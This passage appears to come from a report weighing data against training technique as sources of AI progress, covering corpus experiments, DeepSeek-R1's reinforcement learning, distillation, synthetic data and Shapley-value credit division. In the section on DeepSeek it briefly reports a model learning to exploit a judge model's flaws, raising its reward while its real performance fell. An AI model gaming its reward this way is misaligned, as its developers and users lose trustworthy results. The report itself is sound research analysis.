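| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from technique. The logarithms of the gains are 1.08 for data and 0.57 for technique, so data accounts for about 66 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

### Gains that overlap

That 66 percent is correct only if the two gains multiply, and the last row of the table shows that they don't. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the models with both a new corpus and a new recipe were only about 15 times (1.57^6) as efficient as the 2019 starting point. Even the top of Patel and Han's range for the joint rate, 1.65 times a year, gives only 20.

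Data's share therefore depends on which change comes first. If a developer changes the corpus first, the gain is 12.0 times, and the new recipe multiplies it by only 1.25 (15/12.0), so data accounts for 92 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the developer changes the recipe first, the gain is 3.7 times, the new corpus multiplies it by about 4, and data's share falls to 52 percent. The experiment supports the claim that data contributed at least half of the gain at this scale and on these benchmarks, but it doesn't support any single figure between 52 and 92 percent.

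Patel and Han also found that the effects of recipe and corpus on benchmark scores are nearly additive. They trained all 49 pairings at a budget of 3.16 × 10^18 operations and modelled each score as an average plus an amount for the recipe and an amount for the corpus. This sum explained 88 percent of the variation. They concluded that a better recipe mostly doesn't need a particular corpus to be useful, and that a better corpus mostly doesn't need a particular recipe.

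A new corpus and a new recipe can add their full score gains when combined, even if the combined compute gain is less than the product of their separate gains. Suppose, in an invented example, that with the old recipe and corpus a model's score rises by 6 points as compute goes from 1 unit to 10, and by 3 more as compute goes from 10 to 100. A new corpus adds 3 points at every budget, so it matches the old 100-unit score with 10 units, a tenfold compute gain. A new recipe that also adds 3 points has the same gain. Together they add 6 points and match the old score with about 3.2 units. The combined gain is about 32-fold, less than the 100-fold gain that multiplying the two would give, because the score rises more steeply at small budgets. Patel and Han's curves may have a similar shape.

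The 88 percent figure is also slightly too high. The sum has 13 adjustable numbers for 49 scores, and a formula that flexible would explain about a quarter of the variation even if the scores were pure noise. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 84 percent. Patel and Han ran each pairing in the grid only once, so some of the unexplained variation is due to chance.

### Small models and easy questions

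The largest budget in the experiment, 10^19 operations, is tiny by commercial standards. By Chinchilla's rule, a run of that size needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText, the oldest and smallest corpus, has 9 billion. The later corpora gave better results because their text was better; at this budget, their larger size could hardly have helped. A commercial model may train on more than 30 trillion tokens, and reaching that total with OpenWebText alone would mean repeating it thousands of times.

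Patel and Han suspected that their result overstates how much large models benefit from higher-quality text. A small model has little capacity, so wasting any of it on junk hurts its performance, while a large model may be able to absorb the junk and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, which forces developers to train on the same pages many times. Patel and Han say this works less well than training on more text of lower average quality.

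Patel and Han also thought that the experiment undervalued technique because its runs were small. As models grow, training tends to break down because the adjustments to the parameters become enormous or vanish, memory runs out, or the work becomes very slow. Much research on technique has gone into preventing these failures, and it saves nothing in a run too small to have them. Other techniques, such as mixture-of-experts, work at smaller sizes but help mainly in large runs. They gave scale as one reason why their joint gain of 1.57 times a year is about half the threefold yearly gain in a well-known estimate from published models.

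The choice of benchmarks mattered too. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, an older and far smaller corpus. The Pile's 22 sources include biomedical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, which are probably little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The order might well reverse on a programming test. GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's on the benchmarks at 10^19 operations, although it had the lower loss on unseen web text. Patel and Han attributed this to noise in the benchmark scores. They also said that the real uncertainty about the recipes was larger than their error ranges, because they had tuned little beyond the step size.

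### Why the fixed-text experiments gave a different answer

Gundlach and colleagues credited nearly nine-tenths of the gain from technique to two changes, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and text. Patel and Han's experiment excluded both, because their oldest recipe, GPT-2's, was already a transformer and they gave every pairing its best division of compute. For the remaining changes in technique, the Gundlach team projected a gain of 2.6 times, and Patel and Han found 3.7. Considering how different the methods were, the results for technique since 2019 roughly agree. The results for data differ because the Gundlach team kept the text fixed and could not have detected a gain from changing it.

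The Gundlach team also measured loss, while Patel and Han measured answers to questions, and a model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal figures. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure.

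Models trained on different corpora can be compared by their loss on the same unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with 13 of its models, using a fixed dataset from its own codebase. The loss fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025. But successive commercial models differ in data, technique and compute at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the faster fall. The choice of unseen text also matters, since a model trained on more code would probably have a lower loss on a test made of code.

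### Filters tested on one recipe

Two projects from 2024 varied only the text, one of them with far larger runs than Patel and Han's. *DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a contest in which entrants choose the training text and use a standard recipe, the reverse of the NanoGPT speedrun. Its organisers also built a corpus, testing one decision at a time. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared ways to choose which pages to keep. The scores below combine results on many benchmarks for models with about a billion parameters.

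| Way of choosing pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules only | 27.5 |
| Rules, then keep pages that others are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Rules, then remove pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Rules, then ask a language model whether each page is useful | 28.6 |
| Rules, then keep pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Rules, then keep pages that resemble chosen examples | 30.2 |

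The best-performing filter was a simple, fast program trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of the desired kind. The choice of examples made a large difference. With a mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, much like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5. With a set of instructions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, it scored 41.0. Keeping the best 10 percent of pages also worked better than keeping 15 or 20 percent.

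These examples look a lot like benchmark questions. To check whether the filter had simply selected copies of test questions, the organisers searched their corpus for questions from two benchmarks, removed the matches and trained again. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, so copied questions don't explain the gains. The check can't rule out that the filter favours pages that explain things in a style that helps on the tests.

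*DataComp-LM* is also relevant to Patel and Han's suspicion that filtering matters less for larger runs. The organisers trained 7-billion-parameter models on their own corpus and on a rival one, FineWeb-Edu.

| Corpus | Tokens | Combined score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DataComp-LM | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
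| DataComp-LM | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

The model trained on the DataComp-LM corpus beat the best FineWeb-Edu model on both measures using half as much text. The models were the same size, so at that score the better corpus had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 2. The gap between the two corpora grew from 5.4 points to 7.0 as the amount of text doubled. The longer runs used about 10^22 operations, over a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. However, a model with 7 billion parameters is still small, and the organisers did not have the resources to train larger ones.

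The same model is also relevant to Millidge's example. Trained on 280 billion tokens, it scored 48.9, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion, scored 49.2. On MMLU it scored 50.8 to Llama 2's 45.8. With a well-chosen corpus, the model nearly matched or beat Llama 2 using a seventh of the text, although the two training recipes were not identical and models trained on the DataComp-LM corpus were weaker at code and mathematics.

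The same source of text can help in one training mixture and hurt in another. Developers often add Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to web text because they trust the quality of these sources. Drawing a third of the training text from such sources raised the score by 2.2 points for C4, an older and more crudely filtered web corpus, but lowered it by 1.2 points for the DataComp-LM corpus, which was already well filtered.

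### Deleting duplicates, and keeping the educational pages

The second project, *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), produced the web corpus that the NanoGPT speedrun now uses. The team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, trained more than 70 models. They changed only the training text within each comparison, and trained two models on each version of the corpus to average out random variation between runs.

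One of their results illustrates why people have to test ideas about data by experiment. The web is full of copied pages, and earlier work had found that deleting duplicates improves a model. Common Crawl consists of many snapshots of the web taken over the years, so the team deleted every duplicate across all 96, starting from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens but hardly improved the models. In one snapshot from 2013, the process had removed about 90 percent of the text. The team trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, and the second model was better. The remaining pages had more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online and appear in later snapshots, where their copies survived. When the team deleted duplicates only within each snapshot, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and the models improved.

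They then used the two parts of the 2013 snapshot as samples of good and bad text. They measured over 50 properties of each, such as the share of lines ending in punctuation, and looked for those that differed. This gave 16 possible filters. After testing, they kept three, which together removed about 22 percent of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent.

A filter for educational content helped much more, at least on some tests. The team had Llama 3, a large language model, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on school-level knowledge. They then trained a small program to imitate the ratings and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher, which reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to the 1.3 trillion of FineWeb-Edu. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33 percent on MMLU after training on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and 37 percent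 after training on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 46 and 57 percent.

Matrix was the best of the other open corpora on MMLU. The model reached 33.6 percent after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu but needed about 300 billion tokens of Matrix to match that score, a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. Averaged over all the benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu led the other public corpora by only about 2 percent. The gain from better text can therefore be large or small depending on the test, which is one reason to be careful with Patel and Han's figure of 12.0.

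Penedo and colleagues also compared the two models' losses on many kinds of text. The model trained on FineWeb was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages and posts on Reddit and 4chan, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. Millidge described the same pattern with his two children. A comparison by loss therefore depends as much on the choice of text as a comparison by benchmark depends on the choice of questions.

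### Is curation a technique?

AI researchers disagree about whether curation counts as data or technique, and Alex Dimakis and Lucas Beyer debated the question in July 2026. If curation counts as technique, most of Patel and Han's 12-fold gain came from technique rather than data.

The case for technique is strong. Common Crawl has been public since 2007, and most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are selections from it, so what was new was the method of selection. FineWeb-Edu's method needed a language model as good as Llama 3 to rate the pages and 6,000 GPU-hours to apply the ratings to the whole corpus, so it depended on earlier progress in technique and compute. Technique can also improve results when the pages stay the same. *DataComp-LM* tried several programs for extracting the text from a web page's code, and the best one raised the score from 20.7, with Common Crawl's own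 text files, to 24.5. Researchers also improve filters the way they improve optimisers, by training small models on each version and keeping whichever does best.

One reason to count curation as data is that a filter changes the examples a model learns from. Another is that anyone can train an old recipe on a finished corpus and benefit without knowing how its makers chose the pages, as Patel and Han did when they trained the 2019 recipe on text from 2025. Their scores were nearly additive, which also suggests that a corpus and a recipe can be improved fairly separately.

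Even if curation counts as data, Patel and Han's experiment gives little support to Morris's argument that breakthroughs come when researchers open up a new source of data. Most of the corpora in the experiment came from a source that developers had been using for years. The gains show that developers had been using it badly, much as the ImageNet winners after 2012 showed that earlier methods had learned too little from the same images.

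Whether curation counts as data or technique also affects what to expect next. Patel and Han relayed a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that past improvements in corpora look like work automated researchers could do, since testing each idea takes only a training run. Curation could therefore speed up, as any technique might. But Patel and Han also thought that choosing more carefully from a fixed archive could bring only limited gains, and they did not test adding to the archive, for example with text from paid experts or other models.

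## Reasoning models, synthetic data and distillation: when data and technique arrive together

Patel and Han could pair any corpus with any recipe because every corpus existed before training began. But reasoning models learn largely from their own attempts at problems, which don't exist until training produces them. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In both cases a technique produces the data, so it is much harder to change one while holding the other fixed.

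### Learning from marked attempts

The best-documented reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a language model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It first trained this model using reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples, to produce a model called R1-Zero.

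At each training step, the model received 32 questions with checkable answers and wrote 16 attempts at each. Each attempt contained reasoning, up to tens of thousands of tokens long, followed by a final answer. A verifier then scored the attempts. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 point or 0. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The verifier did not score the reasoning, apart from a separate reward for putting it in the right place.

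The training program then compared each attempt with the others at the same question by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores were. If 4 of the 16 attempts were correct, the average was 0.25, so each correct attempt got about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, limiting how much the model could change in one step. The next step began with the adjusted model.

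After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. The training took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000, not counting the base model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the compute for this training at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute.

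R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek made R1 by adding training on edited examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning, which brought the AIME score to 79.8 percent.

### Two readings of the same result

Morris counted reasoning models as a breakthrough in data because verifiers provided a training signal that nobody had used at scale. Much in DeepSeek's account supports him. Guo and colleagues concluded that the model's ability depended on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, rather than on large-scale human labelling. The gains were also largest where the verifiers were good. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 39.2 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, but only 49.2 percent against 42.0 on a benchmark of real software repairs, where tests ran too slowly for much reinforcement learning. The team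 left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. When they used another model to judge how helpful answers were, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's flaws, and its rewards kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse.

The first argument for technique is that there was little new data. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics questions from competitions held before 2023, averaging 122 tokens each, or some 3 million tokens in all. As ordinary text to predict, they would have been a negligible addition to the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning made them valuable by turning each question into many graded attempts, much as AlphaZero turned the rules of chess into millions of games.

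The particular algorithm seems to have mattered less than the general approach. DeepSeek's method was a simplified version of an older algorithm, PPO. In a test on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than DeepSeek's method, but it came close once the team had tuned it. As with AlexNet, another method of the same kind might have worked.

### Changing the method and keeping the questions

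Khatri and colleagues tested how much the details of reinforcement learning matter by training one 8-billion-parameter model on the same collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with different methods. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on those, the share of attempts that reached the right answer. As compute grew, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

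R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6. At three times C_mid, it reaches 0.50 if B is 1 and 0.56 if B is 2. The method with B = 2 is more efficient, but both approach the same ceiling.

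Some changes of method altered only the efficiency of training, while others raised its ceiling, the score it approaches as compute increases. Reinforcement learning usually runs two copies of a model, one to write attempts and one to learn from them, and small differences in their arithmetic give the same token slightly different probabilities. Reducing rounding error by calculating the last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain well outside the error margin of about 0.02. For a target between those two scores, the improvement can't be expressed as a saving in compute, because the old method would never reach the target.

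The best method also depended on scale. Training on more problems at each step, or allowing longer reasoning, slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling on performance. A lab that compared these choices in short runs would have picked the wrong ones. Small tests can still be useful, though, because performance follows a regular curve as training continues. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and closely predicted the results at 100,000.

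Their design favours technique, since the questions never changed. The starting model also mattered, since a much larger one trained with the same recipe overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### Models that succeed sometimes

Millidge counts reinforcement learning with verifiers as a real advance in technique. He says it was also an advance in data, because it began to work only when pretrained models could already get some answers right without it.

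This is because the scoring rule compares each attempt with the group's average. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will succeed at least once in about 81 percent of groups of 16. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, that falls to about 1.6 percent, so nearly all the compute spent on the problem is wasted.

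DeepSeek's early failures fit this account. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved a great deal. Epoch AI similarly suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it then.

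A small model specialised in mathematics, Qwen2-Math-7B, also crossed the threshold. After DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on it, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary version tuned to follow instructions. The experiment also addressed a suspicion that R1 owed some of its reasoning to OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had found answers written by those models among the web pages used to pretrain its large model, which might have picked up some reasoning from them. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before OpenAI's o1, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning.

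Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made an argument close to Millidge's in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divided reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. He wrote that researchers had long focused mostly on algorithms, and later on environments, but that the priors turned out to matter most. Those priors came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

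### A teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and in ordinary training the penalty depends on the probability it gives to the one word that was hidden. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) had the student match the probabilities that BERT gave to every word. For the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", BERT considered *day* and *life* likely but also gave some probability to *future*, *story* and *world*. The student could learn from all of these, while the original text supplies only one word.

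The student trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles as BERT, so the text wasn't new. Removing the teacher's probabilities from the training objective lowered the score on GLUE, a set of language tests, by 3.0 points, while removing the real hidden words lowered it by only 0.3. Most of the useful information therefore came from the teacher.

Epoch AI has cited DistilBERT as keeping 97 percent of BERT's capability for 3 percent of the compute. The 97 percent is the ratio of their GLUE scores, 77.0 and 79.5. An older system scored 68.7, so DistilBERT kept only about three-quarters of BERT's lead over it. The 3 percent compares the 720 GPU-hours Sanh and colleagues reported for DistilBERT with the 24,576 they reported for RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained relative of BERT. They gave no figure for BERT itself. They also built DistilBERT from half of BERT's trained layers, and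 its GLUE score was 3.7 points lower when it started from random parameters instead.

The figure also omits the compute that trained the teacher. As Epoch AI points out, a laboratory that has already trained a large model can make a small one cheaply, but this doesn't let it train a better large model with the same budget.

DeepSeek's experiments give a cleaner comparison. Guo and colleagues trained an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba in two ways. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0 percent on AIME, while imitation of 800,000 examples generated with R1 brought it to 72.6 percent. The older, simpler technique worked better because it had better data. But those examples existed only because DeepSeek had already run reinforcement learning on a model twenty times as large, so looking only at the smaller model would credit data with a gain that began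 with technique and compute.

### Textbooks written by a model

A model can also write new training text, called synthetic data. Microsoft's Phi models are the main example, and Millidge cited them as evidence that better data can improve models at a fixed size. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) thought most public code was a poor way to learn programming, since much of it is routine settings or depends on files the learner can't see. They filtered the code for educational value and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write textbooks and exercises. Their architecture and training method were fairly conventional.

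They tested their models on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions from descriptions. These are the scores for a model with 350 million parameters.

| Training text | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Public Python code, unfiltered | 12.2% |
| Public Python code, filtered | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% |
| The same, followed by synthetic exercises | 45% |

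The model trained on unfiltered data had far more training than the one trained on filtered data, but its score had stopped rising. The full-size model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and scored 50.6 percent. StarCoder, which was twelve times as large and trained on about 140 times as much text, scored 33.6 percent.

The exercises made the largest difference, although they contained fewer than 180 million tokens. Each one asked for a Python function that matched a description, as HumanEval questions do. Gunasekar and colleagues checked that the exercises didn't repeat the test problems, but practice in the same format must account for some of the gain. GPT-3.5, which wrote the exercises, scored 47 percent on HumanEval.

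Getting useful text out of GPT-3.5 took some ingenuity, because a model asked repeatedly for a programming textbook tends to write nearly the same one each time. The team varied the topic and the intended reader, and specified the function names in the exercises. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes another way to get variety, starting each textbook from keywords drawn at random from web pages. The Microsoft team behind the next model used 20,000 chosen topics to produce about 20 billion tokens, and predicted in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) that making such datasets would become an important technical skill. If it has, part of what developers spend on data is spent on technique.

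Microsoft's phi-4, from 2024, had 14 billion parameters and an architecture much like that of its predecessor, phi-3. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, totaling about 400 billion tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, phi-3 scored 31.2 percent and phi-4 scored 56.1. Phi-4's teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 50.6. Some of the improvement came from new training methods applied after pretraining, so the data doesn't account for all of it.

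A student model can outperform its teacher because its developers can choose which of the teacher's outputs to train it on. Abdin and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and used the most common answer, which is more reliable than a typical single attempt. They discarded questions on which all the answers agreed, as too easy, and those on which none did, as too hard or unclear. They checked code by running tests. This selection plays much the same role as a verifier in reinforcement learning.

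Synthetic data doesn't supply facts, however. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 percent, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Synthetic data also still depended on people. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people worked substantially better than synthetic ones, and that small errors in the source text badly damaged the synthetic documents made from it.

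### Dividing the credit

In all of these cases, two or more ingredients share responsibility for one result. Suppose a model gains nothing from a new dataset or a new technique alone, but gains 10 points from both together. If we credit whichever arrived last, the technique gets all 10 points when the dataset came first, and the dataset gets them all when the order is reversed. Crediting each ingredient with what would be lost without it doesn't work either, because removing either one loses all 10 points, so the credit adds up to 20, twice the actual gain.

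The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains in 1953. Each ingredient's share, called its Shapley value, is the average of what it adds on arrival across every possible order of arrival. Here, technique and data each add 10 in one of the two orders and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 5. The values always add up to the total gain, and two ingredients that play the same role always get equal shares.

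R1-Zero's AIME scores are a real example, with pretraining and reinforcement learning as the two ingredients. Pretraining alone gave 15.6 percent. Reinforcement learning on a model with random parameters would have given essentially 0, because the model would never have produced a right answer to learn from. Both together gave 77.9 percent. Pretraining adds 15.6 points if it comes first and 77.9 if it comes second, an average of about 47. Reinforcement learning adds nothing if it comes first and 62.3 points if it comes second, an average of about 31. The last-arrival rule would have credited reinforcement learning with 62.3 points, though it used less than 4 percent of the compute.

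The same rule applies to Patel and Han's experiment, where data's share of the gain was 92 percent if the corpus changed first and 52 percent if the recipe did. The Shapley share is the average of the two, 72 percent. This is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show that the gains from data and recipe overlapped. For a developer who already has the new recipe, the relevant figure is 52 percent.

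A correction like Khatri and colleagues' more precise rounding would also get different credit depending on when it was added. It raised the ceiling by 0.09 when added to a basic recipe. The 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well when they removed it from their finished recipe, because other improvements had made training less sensitive to the same problem. They kept it because a larger model still benefited.

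Shapley values also depend on what counts as one ingredient. If a reasoning model needs pretraining text, a verifier and reinforcement learning, and gains 10 points only with all three, each gets 3.3. Data gets 6.7 in total, because the text and the verifier both count as data. Counting the reinforcement learning algorithm and the software for running long attempts separately would make four ingredients and reduce data's share to 5. The calculation also needs a score for every combination of ingredients, so three ingredients require eight scores. For most breakthroughs, nobody has trained all the models needed to get these scores.

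### Arguments about what comes next

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the next large advances would come from a new kind of data. They said the best of the human-produced text and judgements that models had learned from was running out. They expected future agents to learn mainly by interacting with the world over long periods, with rewards based on measurable results rather than people's opinions of a proposed action. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more.

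Sutton repeated the argument at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, he said that training on fixed collections of human data had reached its limit. He thought that language models had no goals or rewards, so they could not judge their own actions or discover new knowledge. An agent that learned from its own observations, actions and rewards would get more data as it became more capable. His description of language models fits pretraining much better than it fits models like R1, which learn from rewards millions of times during training.

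Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* credited progress in AI to computation and general methods. An agent that learns from experience needs an environment to supply data, a technique for learning from it and enough compute to act many times. Someone who attributes paradigm shifts to any of these could therefore claim the era of experience as a success for their view.

In *The Second Half*, Yao argued that pretraining, scale and reinforcement learning on reasoning had become a standard method that could beat most new benchmarks without many new ideas. Researchers would therefore gain more from deciding which problems were worth solving than from inventing better training methods. He pointed out that benchmarks usually have an agent work alone on separate tasks, while people at work consult one another and remember earlier tasks. Silver and Sutton were concerned with the data models learn from, whereas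 Yao was concerned with the data used to test them.

If progress depends on new data, a shortage could slow it down. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers this for the case where AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage: too little data of a kind the developer already uses, data that demonstrates a skill poorly, and no data at all on a skill.

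Forethought accepts that all three could delay the point at which AI systems match human researchers. It expects two further problems after that. First, developers have improved data partly by finding or buying the best human work, but once models surpass people, developers will have to generate better examples. Second, today's models have been trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use the transformer, and no such material would exist for a technique that an AI system had just invented. A new technique can therefore make old data less useful. Forethought thinks these problems would slow every stage by roughly the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate, and it would be surprised if they more than doubled the time needed.

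It argues that AI researchers would overcome the lack of data on most real jobs by inventing learning algorithms that need far fewer examples. These could be developed on digital tasks and then used elsewhere, because learning algorithms carry over between subjects much better than trained models do. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero training procedure works for both games.

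The examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it will need little data in each. AlphaZero could generate its own training data, and the Vision Transformer learned from 300 million images. Forethought's argument therefore depends on AI researchers discovering a technique that reduces the need for data far more than the transformer did.

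## Estimates from published models, company spending and rivals catching up

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with only one thing changed, and the experiments they can afford are thousands or millions of times smaller than commercial training runs. To study progress at full scale, researchers analyse published models and count any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, the method that Millidge criticised.

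Economists have measured technical progress in a similar way since the 1950s, when Robert Solow subtracted the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of the American economy and attributed the rest to technical change. This remainder, called the residual, includes everything the researcher did not count. In machine learning, the residual includes better training data as well as better techniques, plus any error in the estimate for compute.

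Suppose a model from 2020 used 1 unit of compute and scored 50 on a benchmark, and a model from 2023 used 10 units and scored 70. If ten times the compute would have raised the old model's score by 10 points, compute explains half of the improvement, and the other 10 points are the residual. Since a tenfold increase in compute would also add 10 points, a researcher would report a tenfold gain from algorithmic progress, or about 2.2 times a year. But if ten times the compute would have added only 5 points, the residual is 15 points, which is what three tenfold increases would add. The reported gain from the same two scores is then 1,000 times, or 10 times a year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the old model would have scored with more compute, and usually nobody has trained it with more.

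### Image recognition

Fixing the target accuracy avoids this problem. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained popular image networks on ImageNet and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the number of operations needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips 11 times better over the same seven years.

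All the networks were trained on the same images, so better data can't explain the 44-fold gain in efficiency. The gain came mostly from faster learning, since EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes over the images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The exact figure is less certain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 lowers the gain to 30-fold. A small change to the learning-rate schedule also often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4.

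The choice of accuracy target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed that it could change the measured pace by about a factor of ten. They instead modelled accuracy as a function of compute, the number of training images and the year, using data from published image models. They then divided each improvement among these three factors using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

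| Improvement | Algorithmic progress | Compute | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to a large Vision Transformer | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithmic progress accounted for between 25 and 70 percent of most improvements, which made it about as important as compute. Data has no share in the first row because both networks trained on the standard ImageNet pictures, while the Vision Transformer and BiT-L could use Google's collection of 300 million. The last column measures only the quantity of data, so if a developer chose better images without adding any, the formula would count the benefit as algorithmic progress.

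### Where the 22,000 came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They started from Hoffmann's formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters and tokens. They assumed that each parameter and each token counted for more every year, at a constant rate, and found the rate that best fitted the losses. Their main estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year.

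Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for a total gain of 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues got that figure by extending their trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, and they warned against relying on it. No comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Their margin of error for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years gives a total gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17 million-fold.

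Compute in training runs grew about a millionfold over the same period. A million is 10^6 and 22,000 is about 10^4.3, so compute contributed about 58 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in loss from a simple recurrent network in 2012 to GPT-3. They credited 49 percent to more parameters, 32 percent to more text, 2 percent to better use of parameters and 17 percent to better use of text.

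Ho and colleagues counted more text as scaling, together with compute, and better text as algorithmic progress, together with technique. They acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of better text from that of better methods of learning from it. Someone who thinks data matters most could therefore add the 32 and the 17 and claim about half of the improvement, while someone who favours technique could claim the whole 17.

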